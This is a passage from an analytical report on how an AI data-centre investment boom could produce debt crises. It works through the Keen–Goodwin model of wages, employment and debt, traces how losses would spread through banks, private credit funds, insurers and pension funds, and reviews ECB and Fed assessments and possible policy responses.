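|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carvalho and Di Guilmi, 2014 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| *Technological unemployment and income inequality* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
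| Ruggeri and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Occhipinti and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |
| Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | No | Held at present levels | No |

The method is useful because it rules out impossible forecasts. Suppose a forecaster predicts that AI will cut wages, households will pay off their debts, owners will save their gains, investment will stay flat, and profits will soar. Without a larger government deficit or more net exports, the columns would not sum to zero, so at least one part of the forecast must be wrong. The same check applies to optimistic forecasts in which everybody builds up savings and nobody borrows or invests.

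But the accounting allows many outcomes. Suppose that in year 4 of the small economy, owners had raised their spending from 200 to 382.05, which is their income if output stays at 1,000. Workers would then have spent 417.95 and firms 200, so output would have stayed at 1,000, and every row and column would still have summed to zero. Output fell to 669 because the model assumes that owners spend 200 whatever they earn, and this assumption about people's behavior could be false.

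Choosing between such rules requires evidence, and the models here have been tested against little of it. Carvalho and Di Guilmi left a detailed comparison with real data to later work. Ruggeri and colleagues estimated their spending rules from American surveys and accounts, but they took most other values from earlier studies and did not try to reproduce the economy's actual path. Anyone can check the Levy model's forecasts. Its July baseline for 2027 was close to those of the Fed and the International Monetary Fund, but agreement about an ordinary year is a weak test of a model meant for crises.

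The standard mainstream objection to these models comes from the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that rules estimated from past behaviour break down when circumstances change, because people look ahead and adapt. In the small economy, workers borrow for three years as if their old wages were coming back. Workers who foresaw that AI would keep replacing them would cut their spending in year 1, and sensible banks would not have lent them 320.5. On this view, economists should derive spending and lending from what people want and expect rather than from fixed rules, as Fornaro and Wolf do for their capitalists.

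Defenders of stock-flow models reply that people facing an unfamiliar future rely on habits and on what their neighbours do, and that before 2008 lenders made many loans a far-sighted bank would have refused. They add that the mainstream models of that time mostly left out banks and household debt, and so could not have shown the danger. This reply is a better argument for tracking debt than for the models' behavioural rules. If AI visibly threatened an occupation, some of its workers would start saving before they lost their jobs, which would make their lenders safer but cause spending to fall earlier.

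## The Keen model of wages, jobs and debt

Steve Keen's model puts Minsky's theory into equations and is small enough to work through on paper, whereas models that track many groups of people usually need a computer. It follows three quantities: the wage share of income, the share of the labour force with a job, and firms' debt. Keen (1995), in *Finance and economic breakdown*, added bank loans to a model of wages and jobs that Richard Goodwin had published in 1967. The model represents firms that borrow to invest, as the builders of AI data centres do, but it handles falling wages much less well.

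### Goodwin's cycle

Goodwin assumed that workers spend all their wages and owners reinvest all their profits. Each unit of output needs a fixed amount of machinery, so firms have to build more machines before they can produce more and hire. The economy then goes round a loop:

1. Nearly everyone has a job, so workers can win pay rises larger than the growth in what they produce. The wage share rises.
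2. Profits shrink, and firms build fewer machines. Output grows too slowly to employ all the new workers, and unemployment rises.
3. Workers accept smaller rises or even pay cuts, and the wage share falls.
4. Profits recover, and firms build and hire until jobs are plentiful again.

Biologists use equations of the same form for predators and prey. Here the wage share is the predator, because it grows when employment is high and then reduces employment. The cycle in the wage share and employment repeats forever at the same size, which depends only on where the economy started. Firms never spend more than their profits, so there is no debt and no lender can fail.

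### Borrowing to invest

Keen kept Goodwin's account of wages and changed the rule for investment. In his version, firms with high profits borrow from banks to invest more than they earn, while firms with low profits invest less than they earn and repay debt. This is a simple form of Minsky's claim that good years encourage borrowing.

Grasselli and Costa Lima (2012), in *An analysis of the Keen model for credit expansion, asset price bubbles*, worked out where the equations lead. Their symbols and the values in their example are:

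| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ω | Wage share: the part of output that workers receive | Varies |
| λ | Employment rate: the part of the labour force with a job | Varies |
| d | Debt ratio: firms' debt divided by a year's output | Varies |
| π | Profit share after wages and interest: 1 − ω − rd | Varies |
| r | Interest rate after inflation | 3% |
| α | Yearly growth in output per worker | 2.5% |
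| β | Yearly growth of the labour force | 2% |
| δ | Part of the machinery that wears out each year | 1% |
| ν | Dollars of machinery needed for each dollar of yearly output | 3 |
| Φ(λ) | Yearly growth of real wages at employment rate λ | A rising curve |
| κ(π) | Part of output that firms invest at profit share π | A rising curve |

A dot over a symbol means its change per year. The three equations are:

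ω̇ = ω [Φ(λ) − α]

λ̇ = λ [κ(π)/ν − δ − α − β]

ḋ = κ(π) − π − d [κ(π)/ν − δ]

- The wage share rises when real wages grow faster than output per worker.
- The employment rate rises when output grows faster than output per worker and the labour force combined.
- The debt ratio rises when firms borrow more than they need to keep their debt growing in step with output.

Grasselli and Costa Lima write the debt equation in a longer but equivalent form. The term κ(π)/ν − δ is the growth rate of output. If firms invest 16.5% of output, and a dollar of yearly output needs three dollars of machinery, the stock of machinery grows by 5.5% a year before wear and 4.5% after.

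The two curves in the example are:

Φ(λ) = 0.0000641 ÷ (1 − λ)² − 0.0401

κ(π) = e^(20π − 5) − 0.0065

In the model, real wages stay flat when unemployment is 4% and rise 2.5% a year when it is 3.1%. When profits are 10% of output, firms invest 4% of output and use the rest of their profits to repay debt. When profits are 16% of output, firms invest about as much as they earn. When profits are 20%, they invest 36% of output and borrow the 16% of output that profits don't cover.

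### Steady growth or collapse

The economy can settle down only if all three changes are zero. Each equation then fixes one number:

1. For a steady wage share, real wages must grow as fast as output per worker, 2.5% a year. That requires an employment rate of 96.9%.
2. For steady employment, output must grow 4.5% a year, so firms must invest ν(α + β + δ) = 3 × 5.5% = 16.5% of output. They choose to do so when profits are 16.18% of output.
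3. Firms therefore borrow about 0.316% of output a year. For a steady debt ratio, this must increase their debt by 4.5% a year, so the debt ratio is 0.316 ÷ 4.5, or 0.07.
4. Workers receive what is left after profits and interest, 83.6% of output.

The other outcome begins when interest takes so much of firms' income that profits turn deeply negative. Investment drops to its floor, and in the example output shrinks by about 1.2% a year. The labour force and output per worker keep growing, so the employment rate falls by 5.7% a year. Real wages fall by up to 4% a year and the wage share by up to 6.5%. Firms borrow to pay their interest, so debt grows by about 3% a year. Because output is shrinking, the debt ratio rises faster, by about 4.2% a year. Wages and employment fall towards zero, and the debt ratio grows without limit.

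Keen noted that near a breakdown his equations let firms finance exponentially growing debt when in reality they would go bankrupt. Real lenders would stop lending long before then. Because nobody in the model defaults, it can show a debt burden that firms could never repay but not the lenders' losses.

### Stability and the starting point

A steady state is locally stable if the economy returns to it after a small disturbance. Suppose the profit share falls by one percentage point at the 83.6% wage share. On the example's investment curve, firms cut investment by 3.43 points of output, so they borrow 2.43 points less. Slower output growth offsets 0.08 points of that, so the debt ratio's growth falls by 2.35 points a year. The interest bill then shrinks and profits recover. If firms had cut investment by less than they lost in profit, they would have borrowed more to cover the difference,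 and the disturbance would have grown.

For any positive interest rate, Grasselli and Costa Lima's test amounts to κ′(π) × (1 − d/ν) > 1, where κ′(π) is the slope of the investment curve, here 3.43. The steady state in the example easily meets this condition. But the collapse is also locally stable whenever the interest rate is higher than the growth rate of a collapsing economy, and here the interest rate of 3% is well above the growth rate of −1.2%.

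The model has two stable outcomes, and the economy's starting point decides which one it reaches. Grasselli and Costa Lima ran two simulations with the same initial wage share of 75% and the same debt ratio of 0.1. With 75% of the labour force employed at the start, the economy fluctuated and then settled. With 70% employed, it boomed on borrowed money and then collapsed. They also mapped the starting points that lead to the steady state and found that higher starting debt narrows the range of wage shares and employment rates that avoid collapse. At a debt ratio of 5, for example, firms pay 15% of output in interest, nearly as much as their entire profit in the steady state, so an ordinary rise in wages could wipe out their profits.

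In Keen's simulations, the economy settled when the base interest rate was below 4.6% and broke down at or above it. In Grasselli and Costa Lima's version of the model, the size of a positive interest rate has no effect on whether the steady state is locally stable. The difference seems to come from Keen's debt equation, which adds interest to firms' borrowing although he had already subtracted it from their profits. With his numbers and that equation, the steady state stops being stable at a rate of about 4.5%, close to his threshold. If interest is counted only once, the steady state is locally stable at any positive rate with the same numbers.

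Some economies in this family of models neither settle nor collapse. *Endogenous Cycles in a Keen–Goodwin Model with Minsky Debt* (Albarrán-García, Alvarez-Ramírez and García-Azpeitia, 2026) shows that at an interest rate of zero, wages and employment cycle indefinitely, as in Goodwin's model, and debt follows them. A small positive rate can replace the many possible cycles with a single lasting one.

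### Faster productivity growth

The closest equivalent to AI in these equations is a rise in α, the growth rate of output per worker. The table compares the steady states with α at its original 2.5% and at 5%, keeping all other parameters the same.

| | 2.5% growth | 5% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Investment needed for steady employment | 16.5% of output | 24.0% of output |
| Profit share at which firms invest that much | 16.2% | 18.0% |
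| New borrowing each year | 0.3% of output | 6.0% of output |
| Debt ratio | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| Interest | 0.2% of output | 2.6% of output |
| Wage share | 83.6% | 79.4% |
| Employment rate | 96.9% | 97.3% |

When each worker produces more every year, the economy has to grow faster to keep the same share of people in work. Faster growth requires more investment in machinery, and profits rise much less than investment, so firms borrow the difference. They borrow 19 times as much each year, but the debt ratio rises only twelvefold because output also grows faster.

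How far debt rises depends on the investment curve, which Grasselli and Costa Lima took from Keen's later work and did not estimate from company accounts. In the example, firms raise investment by 7.5 points of output when profits rise by less than two points. If they invested 24% of output only once profits reached 24%, they would borrow nothing.

The steady state is no less stable by the local test, even though its debt ratio is twelve times as high. A one-point fall in profits now makes firms cut investment by 4.93 points and borrow 3.93 points less. Slower growth adds 1.41 points back to the debt ratio, because debt is larger relative to output, so the net fall is 2.52 points. Small swings die out slightly faster than before, halving in about 18 years instead of about 20. Productivity growth does not appear in the condition for the collapse to sustain itself.

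Local stability covers only small disturbances, however. Grasselli and Costa Lima mapped the safe starting points for 2.5% growth, but their map doesn't show how large a shock the economy could survive at 5% growth. It may survive only smaller shocks, because it would be carrying more debt when one hit.

### Falling wages cannot reduce sales

In Keen's model, the stock of machinery determines output, and firms always sell everything they produce. Grasselli and Nguyen Huu (2014), in *Inflation and speculation in a dynamic macroeconomic model*, point out that somebody must therefore consume whatever firms do not invest. Consumption then depends on firms' investment plans, not on what households earn.

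In the simulation that started with 75% employment, profits are so high that the investment curve has firms investing 94% of output at the start. That leaves only about 6% for consumption, even though workers receive 75% of output in wages, so households must be saving almost all their income and lending it to firms. Pottier and Nguyen-Huu (2017), in *Debt and investment in the Keen model*, interpret the model this way, with firms borrowing the income that households do not consume, and conclude that it does not need banks to create money.

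The same assumption removes the main danger in the wage-loss case. Suppose productivity growth doubles to 5% while the economy is in its original steady state. At first the employment rate and the wage share each fall 2.5% a year. In Kalecki's accounting, workers would then buy less and firms would lose sales. In the Keen model, the lower wage share raises profits, so firms borrow and invest more and employment recovers. The employment rate ends slightly higher than before, because workers need a tighter job market to win pay rises of 5% a year. Households in the model also have no debts to default on.

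Pottier and Nguyen-Huu found that collapse in the Keen model usually starts with high wages squeezing profits rather than with an overhang of debt. An AI that replaced workers would relieve that squeeze.

One variant in Keen's 1995 paper, in which lenders charge higher interest rates as the debt ratio rises, comes closer to the wage-loss case. The wage share drifted downwards for a long time, which delayed the crisis by keeping profits high enough for firms to go on borrowing. Interest took a growing share of income, and when that share rose faster than the wage share fell, it pushed profits below zero and the economy broke down after only a small boom.

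### Demand, prices, speculation and government

Grasselli and Nguyen-Huu (2018), in *Inventory growth cycles with debt-financed investment*, removed the assumption that firms sell everything they produce. Households consume according to their wages and wealth, firms produce what they expect to sell, and unsold goods go into inventory. Firms also invest less when their machines are idle. In this version a fall in the wage share can reduce sales, which cannot happen in Keen's original model.

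When the model leaves out prices, its long-run results resemble Keen's, but the collapse with unlimited debt makes no sense because it would need an infinitely negative stock of unsold goods. Adding prices rules out unlimited debt. Firms' debts are households' deposits, so as debt grows, households feel richer and spend more, which raises prices and shrinks the debt relative to output. The model instead has a crisis in which wages and jobs vanish while debt stays finite. The 2018 model also produces short inventory cycles when firms react quickly to changes in sales.

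The 2014 model adds prices but still assumes that firms sell everything they produce. Prices follow labour costs, and wages may or may not fully keep up with inflation. Steady inflation lowers the debt ratio and falling prices raise it, much as Fisher argued. At 5% productivity growth, for example, a debt ratio of 0.86 with stable prices would be about 0.67 if prices rose 2% a year and 1.20 if they fell 2% a year. Because prices follow labour costs, a fall in the wage share lowers inflation, which adds to the burden of debt.

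Grasselli and Nguyen Huu also found a slump in which employment tends towards zero while prices fall fast enough to protect real pay for the few people still at work. Average real wages leave out everyone who has lost a job, so they can look healthy in a crisis.

In the original model, firms borrow only to buy machinery. Grasselli and Costa Lima added borrowing to speculate on existing assets, which they call Ponzi financing. This debt grows faster when the economy does, and by their formula it outgrows the economy once output growth passes about 4.3% a year. In their example, output grows 4.5% a year and speculative debt grows 4.9%, just enough to make the steady state unstable. The economy booms temporarily and then collapses from a starting point that would otherwise have been safe.

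Raising productivity growth to 5% lifts output growth to 7%, and speculative debt then grows by more than 15% a year. So the reassuring result of the last table holds only if firms borrow to build new capacity. If faster growth also leads people to borrow against shares or land, it makes the economy much less stable, which is close to what Minsky expected. In the 2014 model, prices and speculation together can produce repeated crises. Grasselli's *From debt crisis to financial crashes (and back)* describes a further version with a stock market, where speculative credit feeds a bubble and the crash damages the rest of the economy.

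Government spending and taxes can stabilize the model. Keen added public spending that grows when unemployment is high and taxes on firms that grow when profits are high. Taxes restrained investment in booms, and spending helped firms service their debts in slumps. The economy no longer broke down at interest rates that had caused it to do so before, though it still went through irregular cycles. Keen doubted that real governments would do as well. If taxes took the same share of income in good years and bad, he expected booms to be as large as without a government and debt crises to remain possible, with public spending mainly helping the recovery afterwards.

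### Tests against data

Researchers have tested Goodwin's model much more than Keen's. Grasselli and Costa Lima summarise early results showing that employment and wage shares tend to move in cycles, but nothing in the data resembles the closed loops of the theory. The best-known test, by David Harvie in 2000, covered ten rich countries. According to *A comment on 'Testing Goodwin'* (2018), it compared the steady state implied by each country's estimated parameters with its average wage share and employment rate. Even a perfect match would provide little evidence about the path between booms and slumps.

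*Testing a Goodwin model with general capital accumulation rate* (2018) compares whole simulated paths with the data. The typical error for the employment rate ranges from 1.4% of its average in the United States to 4.5% in Finland. If 94% of the labour force has a job, an error of 1.4% means predicting unemployment of 4.7% or 7.3% when it is 6%. For the wage share, the errors range from 2.3% in Germany to 9.3% in Norway. The model does not reproduce the smaller cycles within the larger one or the clear downward trend in the wage share. The missing trend matters more for AI, because the wage-loss case concerns a lasting fall in the wage share, and in Goodwin's model the wage share always recovers.

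*Testing the Goodwin growth-cycle macroeconomic dynamics in Brazil* (2013) considers it remarkable that so simple a model finds any support in real data, but notes that the model cannot reproduce the sizes and lengths of recessions. Even a good match would not prove Goodwin's explanation right. *An Analysis of Pseudo-Goodwin Cycles in a Wage-Led Minsky Model* (2025) shows that wages and output can trace a similar loop in an economy where higher wages raise demand and debt drives the cycle. Goodwin's own mechanism, in which higher wages squeeze profits, has the opposite policy implication.

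In *A monetary Minsky model of the Great Moderation and the Great Recession*, Keen (2013) argues that his 1995 model matched the broad pattern of the following years, a long calm and then a crash. He did not estimate the model from data, and he warned in the 1995 paper that time in the model is not meant to correspond to actual years. A model with two stable outcomes can resemble both calm and crisis, so the match is weak evidence that it would predict the next crisis.

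### Versions in which machines replace workers

In the standard model, firms must use machines and workers in fixed proportions. *Minskyan Classical Growth Cycles* (Bastidas, Fabre and McIsaac, 2018) keeps Keen's debt but lets firms substitute one for the other. When jobs are plentiful and wages start to rise, firms use more machinery per worker, which holds back both wages and hiring. In earlier work on Goodwin's model, this turned endless cycles into cycles that die out. Substitution of this kind responds to expensive labour and makes the economy more stable, but AI could replace workers even when wages are flat, because the technology itself is getting cheaper and better.

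*An Extended Goodwin Model with Endogenous Technical Change* (Cajas Guijarro, 2023) makes technical change depend on conditions inside the economy and simulates the United States from 1960 to 2019. Its three main variables are wages, employment and machinery per unit of output, and do not include debt.

No Keen model seems to include AI. To cover the wage-loss case, such a model would need households that spend according to what they earn, as in the 2018 version, and that can also borrow and default. To cover the revenue-shortfall case, it would need at least two kinds of firm, so that the companies building data centres could fail to find customers while the rest of the economy carried on.

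## How losses would spread and what could contain them

Nobody defaults in Keen's model. When real borrowers do, the damage depends on who lent to them and who funds those lenders.

### Who holds the claims

The largest American banks have lent to nearly every kind of company involved in the buildout. The Fed's estimate of close to $1 trillion covers large technology firms, data-centre developers, SPVs, private-credit vehicles and, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026), utilities that take part in financing advanced computing. The risks of these loans differ a great deal, since a utility can repay a bank out of all its customers' electricity bills, while a developer may have only one tenant.

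If borrowers defaulted on 10% of $1 trillion in bank loans and the banks recovered half of the defaulted amount, the banks would lose $50 billion, a little less than JPMorgan Chase earned in 2024. That loss would be painful, but the banks could absorb it, and a 10% default rate is a pessimistic assumption for a group of borrowers that includes the hyperscalers.

Other investors hold most of the riskier claims. Lichtenberg lists high-yield bond funds, life insurers, BDCs and other private-debt vehicles. Insurers and pension funds provided 70% of the money committed to private-credit funds worldwide between January 2017 and May 2026, according to *Stress in global private credit markets and its implications*, a study for the ECB (Cera, Dieckelmann and colleagues, 2026).

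| Holder | Main claims | Who bears a loss | How fast its funders can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large banks | Loans and credit lines to tech firms, developers, funds and utilities | Bank shareholders first | Depositors: the same day |
| Life insurers | Hyperscaler and project bonds, private credit | Shareholders, and policyholders whose payouts follow investments | Slowly |
| Pension funds | Bonds, private credit, shares | Employers, taxpayers or savers | Very slowly |
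| High-yield bond funds | Bonds of weaker developers and AI cloud firms | The fund's investors | Usually any day |
| Private-credit funds and BDCs | Loans to developers, AI and software firms | The fund's investors | After years, or a capped amount each quarter |
| Shareholders | Shares in AI companies | Themselves | They can only sell to someone else |

These claims overlap. If a bank lends $30 million to a private-credit fund and the fund lends it on to a developer, the same $30 million counts as both bank exposure and private credit. The losers differ in the wage-loss case, where the first would be banks, the government-backed companies that guarantee many American mortgages, and the funds that lend to software firms.

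### One tenant that stops paying

The data centre in the earlier example cost $10 billion and started with an $8 billion loan at 7%. Its tenant is a young AI cloud firm. After two years of payments, the developer still owes $6.8 billion. Banks and insurers hold $4.8 billion of this as a senior loan, and ten private-credit funds hold the other $2 billion as a junior loan, which the developer repays only after the senior loan.

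1. The tenant runs short of cash and misses a rent payment. The lease gives it a few weeks to catch up, and it fails to.
2. If another company has guaranteed the rent, the lenders turn to the guarantor. Nvidia's guarantee at the Ohio campus, for instance, takes effect as each lease begins, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If the guarantor pays in full, its own shareholders bear the loss and the lenders lose nothing.
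3. This site has no guarantor. The developer pays its lenders out of a reserve of about $570 million, enough for six months, and looks for a new tenant.
4. Other sites are empty too. The best offer would bring in $0.8 billion a year, and the loan payments are $1.14 billion. The reserve runs out and the developer defaults.
5. The lenders seize the site and sell it for $5 billion. The developer's shareholders lose their $2 billion. The senior lenders recover everything, and the ten funds share the remaining $200 million and lose $1.8 billion.
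6. Each fund loses $180 million. Each owns $10 billion of loans, paid for with $7 billion from investors and $3 billion from a bank, in line with the average leverage of around 30% that Cera and colleagues cite for American funds. The investors lose 2.6% of their money and the bank loses nothing.
7. A pension plan with 2% of its assets in one of the funds ends up about 0.05% poorer.

A single failure does little harm beyond the developer. The bank that lent to a fund loses nothing until the fund's loans lose 70% of their value, because the investors' $7 billion absorbs losses first. Losses spread further when many tenants fail together. If the site in step 5 had sold for $4 billion because twenty others were on the market, the senior lenders would also have lost $800 million.

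*Bubble or Nothing* (2025), a report by Advait Arun for the Center for Public Enterprise, an American think tank, describes how the failures could multiply. AI companies finance one another's growth, so one company's debts support another's income. If new lending to data centres suddenly stops, owners who were relying on it to cover a shortfall have to sell, which lowers the value of other data centres. Minsky described this kind of forced selling, and it can happen while most tenants are still paying.

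### How the damage could grow

Private funds can pass stress to banks before anyone loses money on a loan. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of loans and $10 billion of its shareholders' money, and has promised to lend funds another $6 billion on request. In a panic, the funds all draw on that credit to meet withdrawals and support troubled borrowers. The bank has to find $6 billion, and its capital falls from 10% of its loans to 9.4%. To return to 10%, it must cut other lending by $6 billion, so a furniture maker with no link to AI may lose its overdraft. Regulators count some loans to funds as less risky than ordinary ones, which would soften the effect. The same funds also keep cash at banks and may withdraw it in the same week. The ECB's *Financial stability vulnerabilities remain elevated as geoeconomic shock unfolds* (2026) lists exposure to non-banks as a credit, liquidity and funding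 risk for euro-area banks.

Estimates of bank lending to such borrowers vary widely with which firms they count. PYMNTS's *Fed Stability Report Warns About Risks From Private Credit and Stablecoins* gives the Fed's figure for lending to all non-bank financial firms, $2.3 trillion at the time. The consultancy Continuum Economics cites an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate of $497 billion for private-equity and private-credit funds in mid-2025, and does not regard that as a major problem for banks globally. The IMF estimate is the better guide to lending that could fund AI data centres, while the Fed's figure better reflects what banks would face in a general panic.

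Withdrawals from the funds themselves are slower. A BDC with $10 billion of loans and $3 billion of debt that pays out the usual maximum of 5% of investors' money each quarter, and attracts no new money, has about $8.7 billion of loans left after a year. Its debt has risen from 30% to 34% of its loans. This is much slower than a bank run, but the fund will have sold whatever loans were easiest to sell, so the remaining investors own a worse portfolio. High-yield bond funds have less protection, because most let investors leave any day.

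Hedge funds can amplify a fall much faster. A fund that holds $100 million of bonds, bought with $10 million of its own money and $90 million of borrowed money, loses half its capital if the bonds drop 5%. To return to ten dollars of bonds per dollar of capital, it must sell $45 million of the $95 million it has left. Hedge funds use this much borrowing mainly to trade government bonds, but a loss elsewhere may force them to sell those bonds. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* for November 2026 reports that hedge funds reducing their borrowing helped push up French government bond yields. Little of the stress reached other markets. According to 樊, the Fed finds that a small number of funds account for most of the record hedge-fund leverage in the United States, so a few forced sellers could have a large effect.

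Downgrades spread losses through rules and contracts. When a rating agency moves a bond below investment grade, regulators make insurers hold more capital against it, and many bond funds have to sell it or stop buying it. A downgrade can also lower the value of debt whose own payments are secure. If Meta's rating fell, Hyperion's bonds would lose value because Meta pays the rent. If Broadcom weakened, the loans it guarantees for Anthropic's chips would lose value even if Anthropic paid on time.

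Losses would also spread through shareholders, who would spend less. In Hepp's severe case, AI-linked shares lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion. If owners cut their spending by 1.6 cents for each dollar lost, consumption falls by $160 billion to $224 billion a year. At 3 cents, it falls by $300 billion to $420 billion. Foreigners own some of the shares, so American households would bear only part of the loss. Even so, the drop in their spending in one year could easily exceed the $60 billion to $140 billion that lenders to AI infrastructure lose in the same scenario. Shops and restaurants would be affected first, and their lenders some months later.

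A halt in AI construction could be the most damaging channel, because it cuts other companies' income directly and needs no defaults. In October 2026, weaker borrowers came close to the point where building stops. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds traded at yields above 15%, about ten percentage points more than US Treasuries, which is roughly where investors start to call a bond distressed, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Investors doubted that CoreWeave could sell more of these bonds. It could still issue shares or borrow against customer contracts, but its loan agreements cap borrowing against contracts at 90 cents per dollar of contract if the customer has an investment-grade rating and 75 cents if not. The 75-cent cap applies to the leading AI developers, so on a $10 billion contract with one of them, CoreWeave has to find $2.5 billion elsewhere.

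If smaller firms could no longer raise money, the hyperscalers could keep building, which would limit the damage. If the hyperscalers cut back too, chip suppliers, builders and electricians would lose sales in the same quarter. Some of those firms buy AI services, and AI budgets are among the easier costs to cut. Lower AI revenue would then give lenders another reason to lend less.

### The ECB's private-credit exercise

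Cera and colleagues tested part of this chain for the ECB's May 2026 stability review. They estimated what euro area banks, insurers and pension funds would lose in a severe shock to global private credit, adding losses in three stages.

| Stage | What happens | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Companies default on private loans | 10% default and lenders lose half of what they are owed; among software firms, 30% default and lenders lose 80% |
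| 2 | Software firms also default on high-yield bonds and on bank-arranged loans to heavily indebted companies | 30% default, lenders lose 80% |
| 3 | Frightened investors sell | Share prices fall 30%, and high-yield bonds lose 25% of their value |

Banks lost no more than 1.3% of their equity, even with all three stages combined. They had lent only €62.5 billion to private credit, and they are repaid before other investors. Insurers lost the most in euros, and pension funds lost the most relative to their size, as Insurance Journal (2026) also reported. FStech's *Eurozone not systemically vulnerable to private credit risks, ECB says* puts the insurers' loss at more than €300 billion, and Asia Business Daily's *ECB* puts the pension funds' loss at 5% to 6% of their assets.

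Very little of the insurers' and pension funds' total losses came from private credit. Insurers hold about €211 billion of it. If a fifth of that were loans to software firms, they would lose 8.8% of their private credit holdings under the first-stage assumptions, or about €19 billion. Pension funds hold about €52 billion, and the same calculation gives a loss of €4.6 billion, around 0.1% of their assets. Nearly all the rest of the losses came from falling share and bond prices.

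Cera and colleagues chose the 30% fall in share prices, which they call a tail-risk assumption. Their result therefore means that a crash would hurt insurers and pension funds much more than bad private loans would, but it is not evidence that bad private loans would cause one. The insurers' figure is an upper estimate, because it may include shares in their own subsidiaries, and holders of policies linked to investment funds would bear part of the loss.

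Some of the exercise's assumptions make its result too mild for an AI bust. Cera and colleagues held the prices of investment-grade bonds constant, including those of hyperscalers. In a revenue shortfall, hyperscalers' bonds would probably fall along with their shares, and insurers and pension funds own many of the bonds. The exercise also starts from the amount of private credit in 2025. Market participants told the ECB that private credit could supply up to 30% of the $3 trillion they expect data centres to need in the next few years. That would be up to $900 billion, compared with an American private credit market of about $1.4 trillion at the end of 2024.

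Cera and colleagues compare that $1.4 trillion with the $1.5 trillion of American subprime mortgages in 2006. Private credit was much smaller relative to GDP, at 4.7% against 10.9%, and its funds borrow less and rely mostly on long-term money. They conclude that private credit alone is unlikely to threaten the euro area's financial stability at present. The evidence supports that conclusion for the exposures they measured. The main doubt is how long the measurements will stay accurate.

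American officials have published less on AI specifically. The Fed's annual test of its largest banks covers the loans in the $1 trillion, but a test limited to banks would miss most of the losses in the ECB's exercise. Fed chair Kevin Warsh said in November 2026 that staff had begun to model AI scenarios ranging from a growth boom to a disappointment, according to Lichtenberg.

The Bank of England reported in November that repeated swings in investors' expectations of AI profits, an energy shock and worries about government debt had shaken markets since July, but that stress had spread only a little between markets. It still thinks complex and circular AI financing is making contagion more likely. Several months without serious contagion suggest that markets can handle moderate shocks, but markets have not yet had to cope with the failure of a large AI borrower.

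### What a survey of 23 people can show

In the Fed's autumn survey, 20 of 23 respondents (87%) named AI when the New York Fed asked which shocks could most threaten the financial system over the next 12 to 18 months. The respondents came from brokers, banks, investment funds and advisory firms. Ten out of twenty named AI in the spring, and 30% did in November 2025, according to WICPA's *Fed survey* (2025).

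Each respondent accounts for over four percentage points of the result. If the 23 were a random sample of market professionals, the true share could plausibly lie between 68% and 95%, compared with 30% to 70% for the spring survey, so the increase would probably be real. But the respondents are the New York Fed's own contacts, the group can change between surveys, and people who talk to each other and read the same news tend to worry about the same things.

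Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that survey respondents had in mind cyberattacks and a drop in AI profits that drags down share prices, as well as complicated financing. According to 樊, they mentioned AI more often than cyberattacks or unsustainable government debt but thought those two would have the most severe consequences. The survey is good evidence that AI became a leading concern for investors within a year, but it is weak evidence about the probability of a crisis because respondents can name a risk without expecting it. Their concern may help if it leads lenders to ask for bigger safety margins.

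### What could stop the spread

Bank capital helps protect everyone who depends on banks from losses at troubled funds. American banks reported regulatory capital near record highs in the Fed's November readings, though they also had large unrealised losses on fixed-rate assets. On a stricter measure that deducts some of those losses, the largest banks were only close to their ten-year median, according to the Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the Financial Sector* from May, while regional banks had improved. The ECB also considers euro-area banks strong, and expects an AI correction to reach them through their links to non-banks. Bank capital does not protect pension funds or life insurers. Large life insurers matter more here, and their leverage was near its historical high in the Fed's November readings.

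Central banks can lend to sound institutions that are short of cash, or buy bonds that everyone is trying to sell at once. Such support would stop the hedge fund's forced sale of $45 million of bonds from setting off others. It would not help the developer in the example, who owes $6.8 billion on a site worth $5 billion, because another loan would leave the developer just as insolvent. Central banks also deal mainly with banks and bond dealers, so support for a private-credit fund would normally have to pass through a bank.

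When a borrower owes too much, reducing the debt is the better remedy. Suppose the lenders to the empty data centre accept the new tenant at $0.8 billion a year instead of selling. Over ten years at 7%, that income can repay about $5.6 billion. If the lenders cut the debt from $6.8 billion to $5.6 billion, they lose $1.2 billion, which is $600 million less than in the sale, and they avoid a cheap sale that would lower the value of other sites. A few private credit lenders who hold a loan to maturity can agree on new terms more easily than thousands of bondholders can. But lenders can also use new terms to avoid admitting a loss, for example by adding unpaid interest to a debt that the site will never repay.

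Restructuring is harder for households, because a bank with 100,000 mortgages cannot take its time negotiating each one. In the wage-loss case, income support addresses the cause. The couple whose income fell from $150,000 to $90,000 were $20,000 a year short, and a payment of that size would keep them in their house. Paying that much to ten million such households would cost $200 billion a year. One year of payments would therefore cost slightly more than the roughly $190 billion that lenders would lose in total in the earlier illustration, which makes income support poor value as a way to protect lenders. The stronger argument for it is that the households would also keep spending, which protects other people's jobs and other lenders' loans. Temporary support suits workers who will find similar pay again, but it mostly gives the others time to sell their houses in an orderly market.

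Disclosure could stop investors from fleeing sound borrowers along with bad ones. Barr warned that opacity can make sell-offs worse because nobody knows where the risk is. A pension manager who cannot find out whether a fund owns the failed tenant's loan has good reason to leave all such funds. Cera and colleagues want regulators to agree on a single definition of private credit and share the data they already hold. Better information would help most if it were published before a shock. Publishing it during one might speed up the fall of the weakest funds, though that could be worth it to spare the rest.

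The ECB considers protections against system-wide risk less developed for non-banks than for banks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026). The European Union limits borrowing by funds that make loans, regulates withdrawals from long-term investment funds, and lets insurance supervisors consider system-wide risk under a revised law. Cera and colleagues point out that some private credit falls outside these rules.

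*Institute Strong Firewalls That Avert Financial Risks*, from the AI Now Institute, an American research group, goes further. It proposes federal rules to keep pension funds out of speculative securities tied to data centres, possibly by making them sell what they have. That would protect savers from losses they may not know they face, but it could be worse for financial stability. Pension funds can hold a falling bond for years because their members cannot all withdraw their money at once, while the buyers who replaced them might depend on short-term loans. If the rule took effect during a slump, it would also create the forced sales that regulators want to avoid. A limit on new purchases would carry less of that risk.

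### Why the response may be weaker in late 2026

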